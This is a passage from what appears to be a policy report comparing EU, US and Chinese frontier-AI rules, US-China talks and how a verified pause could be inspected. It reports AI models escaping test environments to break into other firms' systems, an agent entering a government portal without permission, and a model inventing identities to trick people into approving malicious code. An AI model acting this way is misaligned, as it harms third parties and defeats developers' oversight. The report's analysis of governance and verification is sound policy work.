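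The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to postpone part of it. A rival government deciding how far to trust an EU commitment would notice that difference in speed, even though changing dates is much easier than writing a law.

### Enforcing the model rules

The amendment delayed the high-risk duties but gave the Commission's AI Office more power. The office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections and impose daily penalties for continuing violations of the rules on those systems.

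Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

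The first hard case had already arrived in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Anthropic and Google reported similar incidents. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

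By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that the safety duties start then too. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers an unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules would miss some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, and a developer could avoid them for longer by keeping its best model for internal use.

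### State laws in the United States

Congress has never passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several states then started to write their own rules. Many technology companies and Republicans wanted to stop them, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

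Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a draft federal law to override state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the state's law about a week later, and California's took effect on schedule.

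- California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It sets the same revenue threshold and also requires a safety framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.
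- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's. Its duties resemble California's, and from 2028 it adds a yearly audit by an independent body.

These laws mostly make companies disclose what they have decided to do, and do not let a state block a model because it is dangerous. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that provision out of the final law. Penalties are also much lower than in Europe. The EU could fine a developer with $30 billion in yearly turnover up to $900 million, while California can fine it at most $1 million per violation.

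### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 the mood in Washington had changed. In September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined consumer and AI safety organisations in asking the Senate for binding federal standards that would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

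The bills differ in how much they require of developers. The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is the closest any of the three comes to the kind of limit a treaty might contain.

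None of the proposals will become law soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A separate set of bills in the Senate had no timetable for a vote. Like the bills on DNA screening, unfinished AI bills lapse in early January 2027. Even if Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act in December 2026, most of its measures would not have started until mid-2028.

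Developers say they want federal rules, but they disagree with campaigners about what those rules should contain. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

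The executive branch has moved ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration tried to clear away state rules, but it now supervises frontier models fairly closely. No frontier AI law requires this supervision, so a later president could end it.

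### What China regulates

China regulates AI mainly through administrative rules for particular technologies. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and rules on synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* followed in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company or laboratory uses only internally or for research.

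Before opening a chatbot to the public, its developer must use lawfully obtained training data, carry out a security assessment and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the internet. Officials can delay or refuse the registration. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 generative AI services.

A technical document issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks that the security assessment covers, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. The developer must have at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions it should answer. The last requirement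 stops developers from passing the test with a model that refuses to discuss anything about China.

Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file. Platforms have to look for these marks and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated. The rules are meant to prevent fraud and false rumours, but they also help the state trace who made something and where it spread.

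These rules barely cover catastrophic risk. The required tests mostly check what a model writes in answer to questions, so a model could pass and still be able to break into computer networks or help design a pathogen. In September 2025 a government-backed committee published a safety framework that discusses loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the framework is voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks without defining any threshold.

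China does have one advantage over the others, because its officials already see each public chatbot before launch and can keep it off the market. If the government decided to test for dangerous capabilities too, it could add those tests to the existing procedure. But the procedure would still not cover models that developers keep for internal use, and anyone abroad can download the model weights that Chinese companies publish and run them outside the registration system.

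### One model in three places

Suppose a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it as a chatbot in the EU, the United States and mainland China in January 2027. Few real models are available in all three. American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a large Chinese company is most likely to be in this position.

| | EU | United States | China |
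| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Pass a security assessment and register |
| Government approval | Not needed, but the Commission can restrict the model later | No law requires it | Needed for a public service |
| Content labels | Machine-readable marks | None under the three frontier laws | Visible and hidden labels |
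| When something goes wrong | Report serious incidents | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Stop illegal output, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Outside checks | The Commission may evaluate the model | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Officials may inspect the service |

The company can meet most of these duties together. It can reuse one set of safety tests for the EU and the American states, and could probably adapt one system of hidden marks for the EU and China. Only the Chinese content rules would force it to make the model behave differently in one market.

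If the company also sells a tool built on the same model for ranking job applicants, the EU's high-risk duties will not apply to that tool until December 2027. They may never apply if the company does not substantially change the tool after that.

Suppose that an earlier version of the model, still in testing, had broken into another firm's computers without hurting anyone. The EU's incident rules might not apply because the model was not on the market. California defines a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. The company would have to report the intrusion there only if, for example, the model had also deceived its developer to get round its controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. China's generative AI rules would not apply because the public could not use the model. All three jurisdictions have laws against hacking, but those laws concern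 what people do, and no person chose the target here. The three systems can therefore miss the incident that would worry a rival government most, even though they impose many duties on the finished chatbot.

### Competition between regulators

Governments watch one another's rules because companies can move or withhold investment. If each government relaxes its rules a little to attract business, all of them may end up with weaker rules than any would have chosen alone. Economists call this a race to the bottom. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes an opposite process, the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because the EU market is too valuable to leave and making one product is cheaper than making several. Other governments may then copy the rules, since their own companies already follow them.

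As with DNA screening, how far a rule spreads depends on whether a company can apply it in only one market. Suppose testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs $50 million and the company earns $400 million in profit in Europe. It will run the tests, and because it sells the same model elsewhere, people outside Europe benefit from what it learns. But if the tests lead it to add a filter that annoys some customers, it can turn the filter on only for Europeans. The EU's rules are therefore more likely to spread knowledge about a model than restrictions on its use.

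There is some evidence that the EU's rules influence companies and laws elsewhere. American developers signed the code of practice for models, and Gao reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, are on the first list of signatories to a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses and on models trained using very large amounts of computing power. California's safety frameworks also resemble the EU's, but they are weaker evidence because leading companies had frameworks before the EU's code existed.

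The evidence against the EU's AI rules becoming a global standard is at least as strong. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some of its models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty there, which showed that a company could leave part of the market instead of complying. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that has no penalties. After business opposition, Colorado legislators postponed their 2024 law on high-risk systems, the American law most like the EU's, before it took effect. South Korea promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The EU's postponement of its own high-risk duties also gives other governments a reason to wait before copying them.

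Some rules have held or become stricter, however, so this is not all a race to the bottom. The EU loosened its rules for ordinary business uses of AI but kept the duties on the most capable models and began enforcing them on time. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added audits. Competition for investment seems to weaken rules where the harm is familiar and spread across many small decisions. For the most capable models, the incidents of 2026 have so far pushed governments to keep or tighten the rules.

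### Useful experiment or obstacle

Some scholars see benefits in this variety. Like voluntary pledges, it avoids locking in an early mistake worldwide. A worldwide law modelled on the EU's 2021 draft, for example, would have left out general-purpose models. With several systems, legislators can find out whether 72 hours is long enough to write a useful incident report, whether auditors can discover anything the company has not told them, and whether registration slows developers much. Americans often make this argument for state laws, which the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis compared to laboratory experiments.

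Comparing places with different laws can show how well their paperwork rules work, but it is much less useful for judging which rules prevent catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year under one set of rules and a 2 per cent chance under another, there is about a 74 per cent chance that neither place will have one in ten years (0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰), in which case legislators would learn almost nothing about which rules are better. The places being compared also affect one another. A pathogen or self-spreading software from the country with the weakest rules will harm the others too, however good their own laws are.

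Those who want common limits also worry that each system's definitions will become difficult to change. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk under EU law but is below California's threshold of 10²⁶, while Chinese registration depends mainly on whether the public can use the service. Companies build compliance departments around such details and then resist changes to the rules. Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as a frontier model before setting common limits.

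This obstacle is real but probably not the main one. Negotiators can convert between thresholds, as trade officials do with product standards, and a treaty can let each country apply a shared limit in its own way. Negotiators find it harder to agree on something that no party has accepted at home, as the talks on the Council of Europe's treaty showed.

The same reluctance would affect a limit on frontier AI. The EU has some power to restrict a model but has set no ceiling on capability. China approves public chatbots but mostly tests their content, and the American laws rely mainly on disclosure. An American president would be in a much stronger position to offer China a licensing system for frontier models if Congress had already passed a law like the MONITOR Act.

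## Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since May 2024. By early December 2026 their governments had agreed that humans should control any use of nuclear weapons, and they had promised a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They had not limited what either country may build. Their presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

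### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first session devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. China also wanted the UN to be the main forum for rules. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

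In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made a similar promise in 2022 and urged China to follow. The statement required little of either side, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance. But both governments published it in almost the same words, which they have not done with any later understanding on military AI.

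Shortly before President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). The White House first presented the talks as a trade reset, while China presented them as the start of a framework for "strategic stability", according to To Vima (2026). By 17 May the White House was also using the phrase, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. In July a Chinese spokesman mentioned an "important consensus" on AI between the two leaders but did not describe it (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)).

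Xi's visit to Washington in September had more definite results. Economic officials first met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Both governments then announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

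The White House said the two sides had agreed on the name "superintelligence" for AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. If negotiators use the word for every chatbot, they will need another one when they want to limit those more capable systems.

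In Shenzhen on 19 November the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but neither government published any terms. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on military AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

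| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trade, Iran and "strategic stability" | "Strategic stability" and, in July, an undescribed "consensus" on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
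| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken remarks on guardrails and on humans in military decisions | AI "always under human control" |

Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks out and attacks one truck has made a military decision, but few officers would call that a major operation. The first version would therefore restrict the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva, while the second would leave most of them unrestricted. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

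The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) gives China's account of the Shenzhen meeting and leaves out the guardrails and the military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent the "security risks" of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) translates the same phrase as "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both meanings, but an American reader may take "security risks" to mean hackers and "safety risks" to mean a system that escapes its developers. Negotiators would have to settle which risks a treaty covers.

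### Who gains more

A limit on AI could leave both countries better off and still fail, because each may care about its position relative to the other as well as its own gain. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco put it into a formula in 1988. If a deal brings a state V and its rival W, the state values the deal at

V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much the state minds its rival gaining more. With k at zero, it looks only at its own gain.

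Suppose a deal is worth 1 to the United States and 4 to China, and k is 0.5 for both. The United States values the deal at 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 and refuses it, although the deal would leave it better off. If China concedes 0.5 to the United States, the gains become 1.5 and 3.5. The United States now values the deal at 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and accepts it, and China is still much better off than without a deal. So concern about relative gains doesn't rule out a deal if the two sides can make the gains equal enough.

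They are a much bigger obstacle when each side thinks the other would gain more from a deal. If each expects to gain 1 while its rival gains 4, both value the deal at −0.5, and a concession that satisfied one would make the other more reluctant. Something like this happened in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for frontier AI development to slow down. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. China's leadership and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

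Either suspicion could be right, depending on the terms. If both countries had to stop at the same level of capability, China could keep going until it reached that level, and the American lead would disappear. If both had to stop adding computing power, the United States would keep its larger stock for as long as the agreement lasted, and China would have given up its chance to catch up.

Grieco's critics replied that a state should mind a rival's larger gain only if the rival could later use it to do harm. The results of the Washington summit fit this view. The leaders renewed a pledge to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, mostly non-sensitive ones such as farm products and holiday decorations, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both armies expect to use AI, so either country could later use a larger gain in AI to harm the other.

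### Chips as an obstacle and as leverage

American controls on chip exports are the clearest case of relative gains in AI policy. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling the best ones to China. American companies lose sales, but the government accepts that loss because it expects China to lose more.

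The policy has shifted. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes the leaders left unresolved.

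The controls make trust harder to build. In the trust game described earlier, China should hold back only if it thinks the United States will probably do the same. A government that tightens controls in the week of a summit looks more like one that wants to win. Xi told Trump in September that the right course was to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). American officials can answer that they have good reason to be on guard. Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that an American lead was the best defence.

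But the controls also give the United States something to trade. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, judged that China went into the Beijing summit hoping to prevent new controls. The two countries have already made one such trade. In autumn 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended sweeping new controls on rare earths, metals needed to make magnets and electronics. Each government had introduced its measure only weeks before, so the trade mostly undid their latest escalation, but it showed that both would give up a control in return for the right concession.

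Neither government has publicly offered to trade chips for limits on AI. Trump took money in exchange for allowing H200 sales to China, which suggests that he was not seeking safety commitments. The United States can bargain with its export controls only if it is willing to lift them, but lifting them would give up the lead they were meant to preserve. A partial trade might work, with China accepting a limit in return for better chips for uses such as medicine or weather forecasting, but someone would have to check how the chips were used.

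American leverage may also be shrinking. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right about both, the United States can bargain with the controls for some years, but will have less to offer each year. It would first need to settle its own position. The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) reported a cabinet rift over China policy on the eve of the summit, and Bessent had openly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about chip restrictions.

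Meanwhile, in December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Britain and several others. This voluntary declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres, aims to reduce dependence on suppliers who might use it for coercion, which in practice means China. It makes chip controls harder to evade, since Japanese and Korean companies make essential equipment and memory chips. It also gives the partners an interest in keeping China out, so a later American president who wanted to relax the controls as part of a deal with China would have to bargain with allies too.

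### China's proposal for a global AI body

China's main institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025. China offered that city as the headquarters. The plan builds on Xi's 2023 initiative, which called for every country to have an equal say in AI governance. China presents the organisation primarily as a way to spread the technology and help poorer countries use it, with common rules as a second aim.

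Many developing countries want this help, as the Barbados summit and the talks on biological weapons showed. The proposal is less attractive to the United States. A body in Shanghai that provided training, equipment and technical standards would tend to spread Chinese products, and under equal voting the United States would have one vote among perhaps a hundred. Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In Grieco's terms, the United States might gain a little from common standards and still refuse them because China would gain more.

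China has also not published a limit on capability for the proposed organisation to enforce, or described what inspections by the organisation it would accept. The organisation would therefore not solve the problem that keeps the two countries from agreeing a binding rule, even if the United States joined.

### Why neither side accepts enforceable limits

In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues attributed the deadlock to America's freedom to regulate at home and China's refusal to open its models to outsiders. They thought both stemmed from a contest for "superintelligence", which each government believes would give the winner a decisive advantage and threaten the loser. They still thought limited coordination was possible in narrow areas.

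The summits since then have mostly been consistent with these predictions. The two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other, both narrow measures, and neither publicly proposed a limit that the other could enforce. The Trump administration has also begun to supervise frontier models closely at home, much as predicted.

But the claim about American incentives is incomplete, because domestic regulation can control American companies but not Chinese ones. If Chinese models are as dangerous as Bessent says, the United States has something to gain from an agreement that restrains them. Its refusal makes more sense if it doubts that China would comply, or believes it can stay far enough ahead not to care.

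The claim about China is harder to test, because nobody has made China a serious offer. Some Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so weights are not always secret. Training methods, unreleased models and the number of chips in use are more sensitive. China might accept checks on data centres but not on the models inside them, or it might refuse both. Its general statements about human control don't show which it would do, because they don't commit it to any inspection.

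Trump has changed his position too often for it to firmly support either view. Days after his "sick conspiracy" remark, he agreed to the dialogue with China. At the same summit, he said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he accepted guardrails and warned on the same day that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A president who changes his mind this quickly might yet agree to limits, but a Chinese planner would probably put little trust in an American promise until Congress had written it into law.

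The incidents of 2026 probably helped bring about the September agreement. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities to trick real people into approving malicious code. This fits Wilkinson and colleagues' view that alarming events weaken governments' resistance, although both the incidents and the agreement were mild.

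### Is China racing at all?

American officials usually assume that China is racing them to superintelligence. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

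Sceptics, including the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, see little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. The central government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and sets targets for how widely people use it, not for how capable it becomes. Chinese companies have also ordered few H200 chips while China builds its own chip industry. A government in such a race would presumably urge its companies to buy every H200 they could get.

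However, the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, have said publicly that they aim to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Chinese companies' demand for rented chips abroad suggests that they want more computing power than they can get at home. The government's effort to build chips domestically could also be preparation for a long race. Published plans are also weak evidence about secret ones, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed.

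Comparisons of spending do not settle the question either. Wilkinson and colleagues give similar investment figures for the two countries, but the real gap is much wider because the American figure counts only private investment and leaves out most of what the large technology companies spend on their own data centres.

Most likely, some Chinese companies are racing, but the state has not made superintelligence its overriding goal. If so, the United States may be treating China as a rival that would race whatever happened, when it might hold back if it felt safe. That mistake could lead China to race, since Chinese leaders who hear that the winner will dominate the world have a good reason to start.

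### What a hotline can do

The incident channel has been compared to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline, which opened in August 1963, was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the new link to explain that American aircraft in the Mediterranean had taken off to help an American ship that Israel had attacked by mistake. The Soviet navy was nearby and might otherwise have misread the flights.

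The hotline made one kind of accident less likely, but it did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened and about 40,000 in 1986. Later agreements made communication more useful by specifying what each side had to report. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident that could lead to a nuclear explosion, and a 1972 agreement set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea.

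The AI channel has no published rules of this kind. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. That matters because a warning is less useful when the other side has little reason to believe it. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and shuts down the cranes in a Chinese port. Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The United States then calls to say it was an accident. If it would always say so after a real accident, and four times out of five after an attack, the call raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to about 56 per cent (1/1.8).

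A caller who also explains how to shut the agent out is more credible, because an attacker would rarely give that away. If only one attacker in ten would, the probability of an accident rises to about 91 per cent (1/1.1). An incident channel therefore works best if the two sides agree in advance to share technical details that an attacker would want to hide. But a government might hesitate to send such details, because they may also reveal what the agent could do and how its developer lost control of it.

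China's record of delaying or declining calls in a crisis is another worry. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official by phone. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American officials tend to see a hotline as most useful when relations are worst, but China has often cut contact to show displeasure. The September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on military crisis communications, which may help if China treats it as binding during a dispute.

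Wilkinson and colleagues recommend contacts between experts as well as between leaders, modelled on the networks that national cybersecurity agencies already use. Engineers who know one another could compare evidence within minutes, before either president had to decide anything. But an American official can pass on a warning only after hearing of the incident. The company would usually know first, and California's law generally gives it 15 days to report.

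## A proposed verified pause on frontier AI

The most detailed plan for an enforceable limit on American and Chinese frontier AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 the group published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments slow AI down together and inspect each other's data centres. The group's *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) explains that the aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040, because the group does not think anyone can prevent it altogether.

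### What Plan A would have both countries do

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. AI development continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040 after five years of safety research.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other would check that it did. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gave four principles for the deal. Governments would slow AI research to a steady pace, make companies publish how they train their models, and let other companies and countries catch up. They would also keep growth in computing power reversible by destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal collapsed. Otherwise both sides would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power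 as before.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the text, describes the checks. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project expects China to agree partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

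Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, in which case an agreement in 2029 would come late. A member of the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

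### What inspectors could and could not detect

Most verification proposals focus on computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, count and restrict.

New chips are the easiest to control, because only a few companies can design or make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) predicts that this supply chain will stay concentrated in the coming years. Finding chips that buyers already have is harder. The paper concludes that if nobody was hiding sites, inspectors could mostly find those with at least the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. If a government was hiding sites, inspectors could not rule out secret ones equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

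The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. Those chips would fill fifteen sites of 100,000 each, and a defector from any site could expose the project.

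Inspectors at a declared data centre would instead check that it does only what its owner says. They could measure its electricity use. During a training run, thousands of chips work in step, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second in one example in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Answering customers' questions produces no such rhythm. But the equipment that delivers the power can suppress a narrow band of frequencies, which hides the rhythm if it falls in that band.

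Inspectors could learn more from records of data traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that they record short codes computed from all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared work accounts for all this traffic. The method cannot detect computers at undeclared sites.

Inspectors could also rerun some of a data centre's computations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a second computer can reproduce a model's answers exactly if the owner records a few technical details and avoids one type of operation. If the owner has falsified 1 per cent of the answers, rerunning 300 chosen at random gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), however large the data centre is.

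Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines several of these methods in a way that would ease the conflict between transparency and security. The owner keeps the confidential records on site and hands over only the codes. When the inspecting side picks a record at random, the owner enters it into a sealed computer that discloses only what both governments have agreed to. Cankaya warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting government treated every mismatch as cheating, but it would not deter cheating if every excuse were accepted.

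This design is a working draft, and no rival governments have tried anything like it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They could probably afford it. Kokotajlo's team expects the initial equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

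None of these methods would reveal a better algorithm. A critic of *AI 2040* argues that researchers may find one so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware, which would make chip counts nearly useless. Plan A is meant to slow research on algorithms, but it also requires companies to publish what they find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a rival proposal, would restrict dangerous research as well as the size of training runs. Enforcing it would require checking what scientists work on, which is harder than checking chips.

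### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Inspections only help governments that want a pause. Roussel and colleagues, whose work introduced the trust game earlier, calculate when a self-interested state would want one. Their model has four variables:

- the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the loser gets nothing
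- the cost C of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely
- technological uncertainty, which makes the winner harder to predict

A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm both states, while a state that pauses has no chance of causing one. Depending on the variables, both states pause, both race, only the leader pauses, or they face a trust problem in which each will pause only if it expects the other to.

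If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

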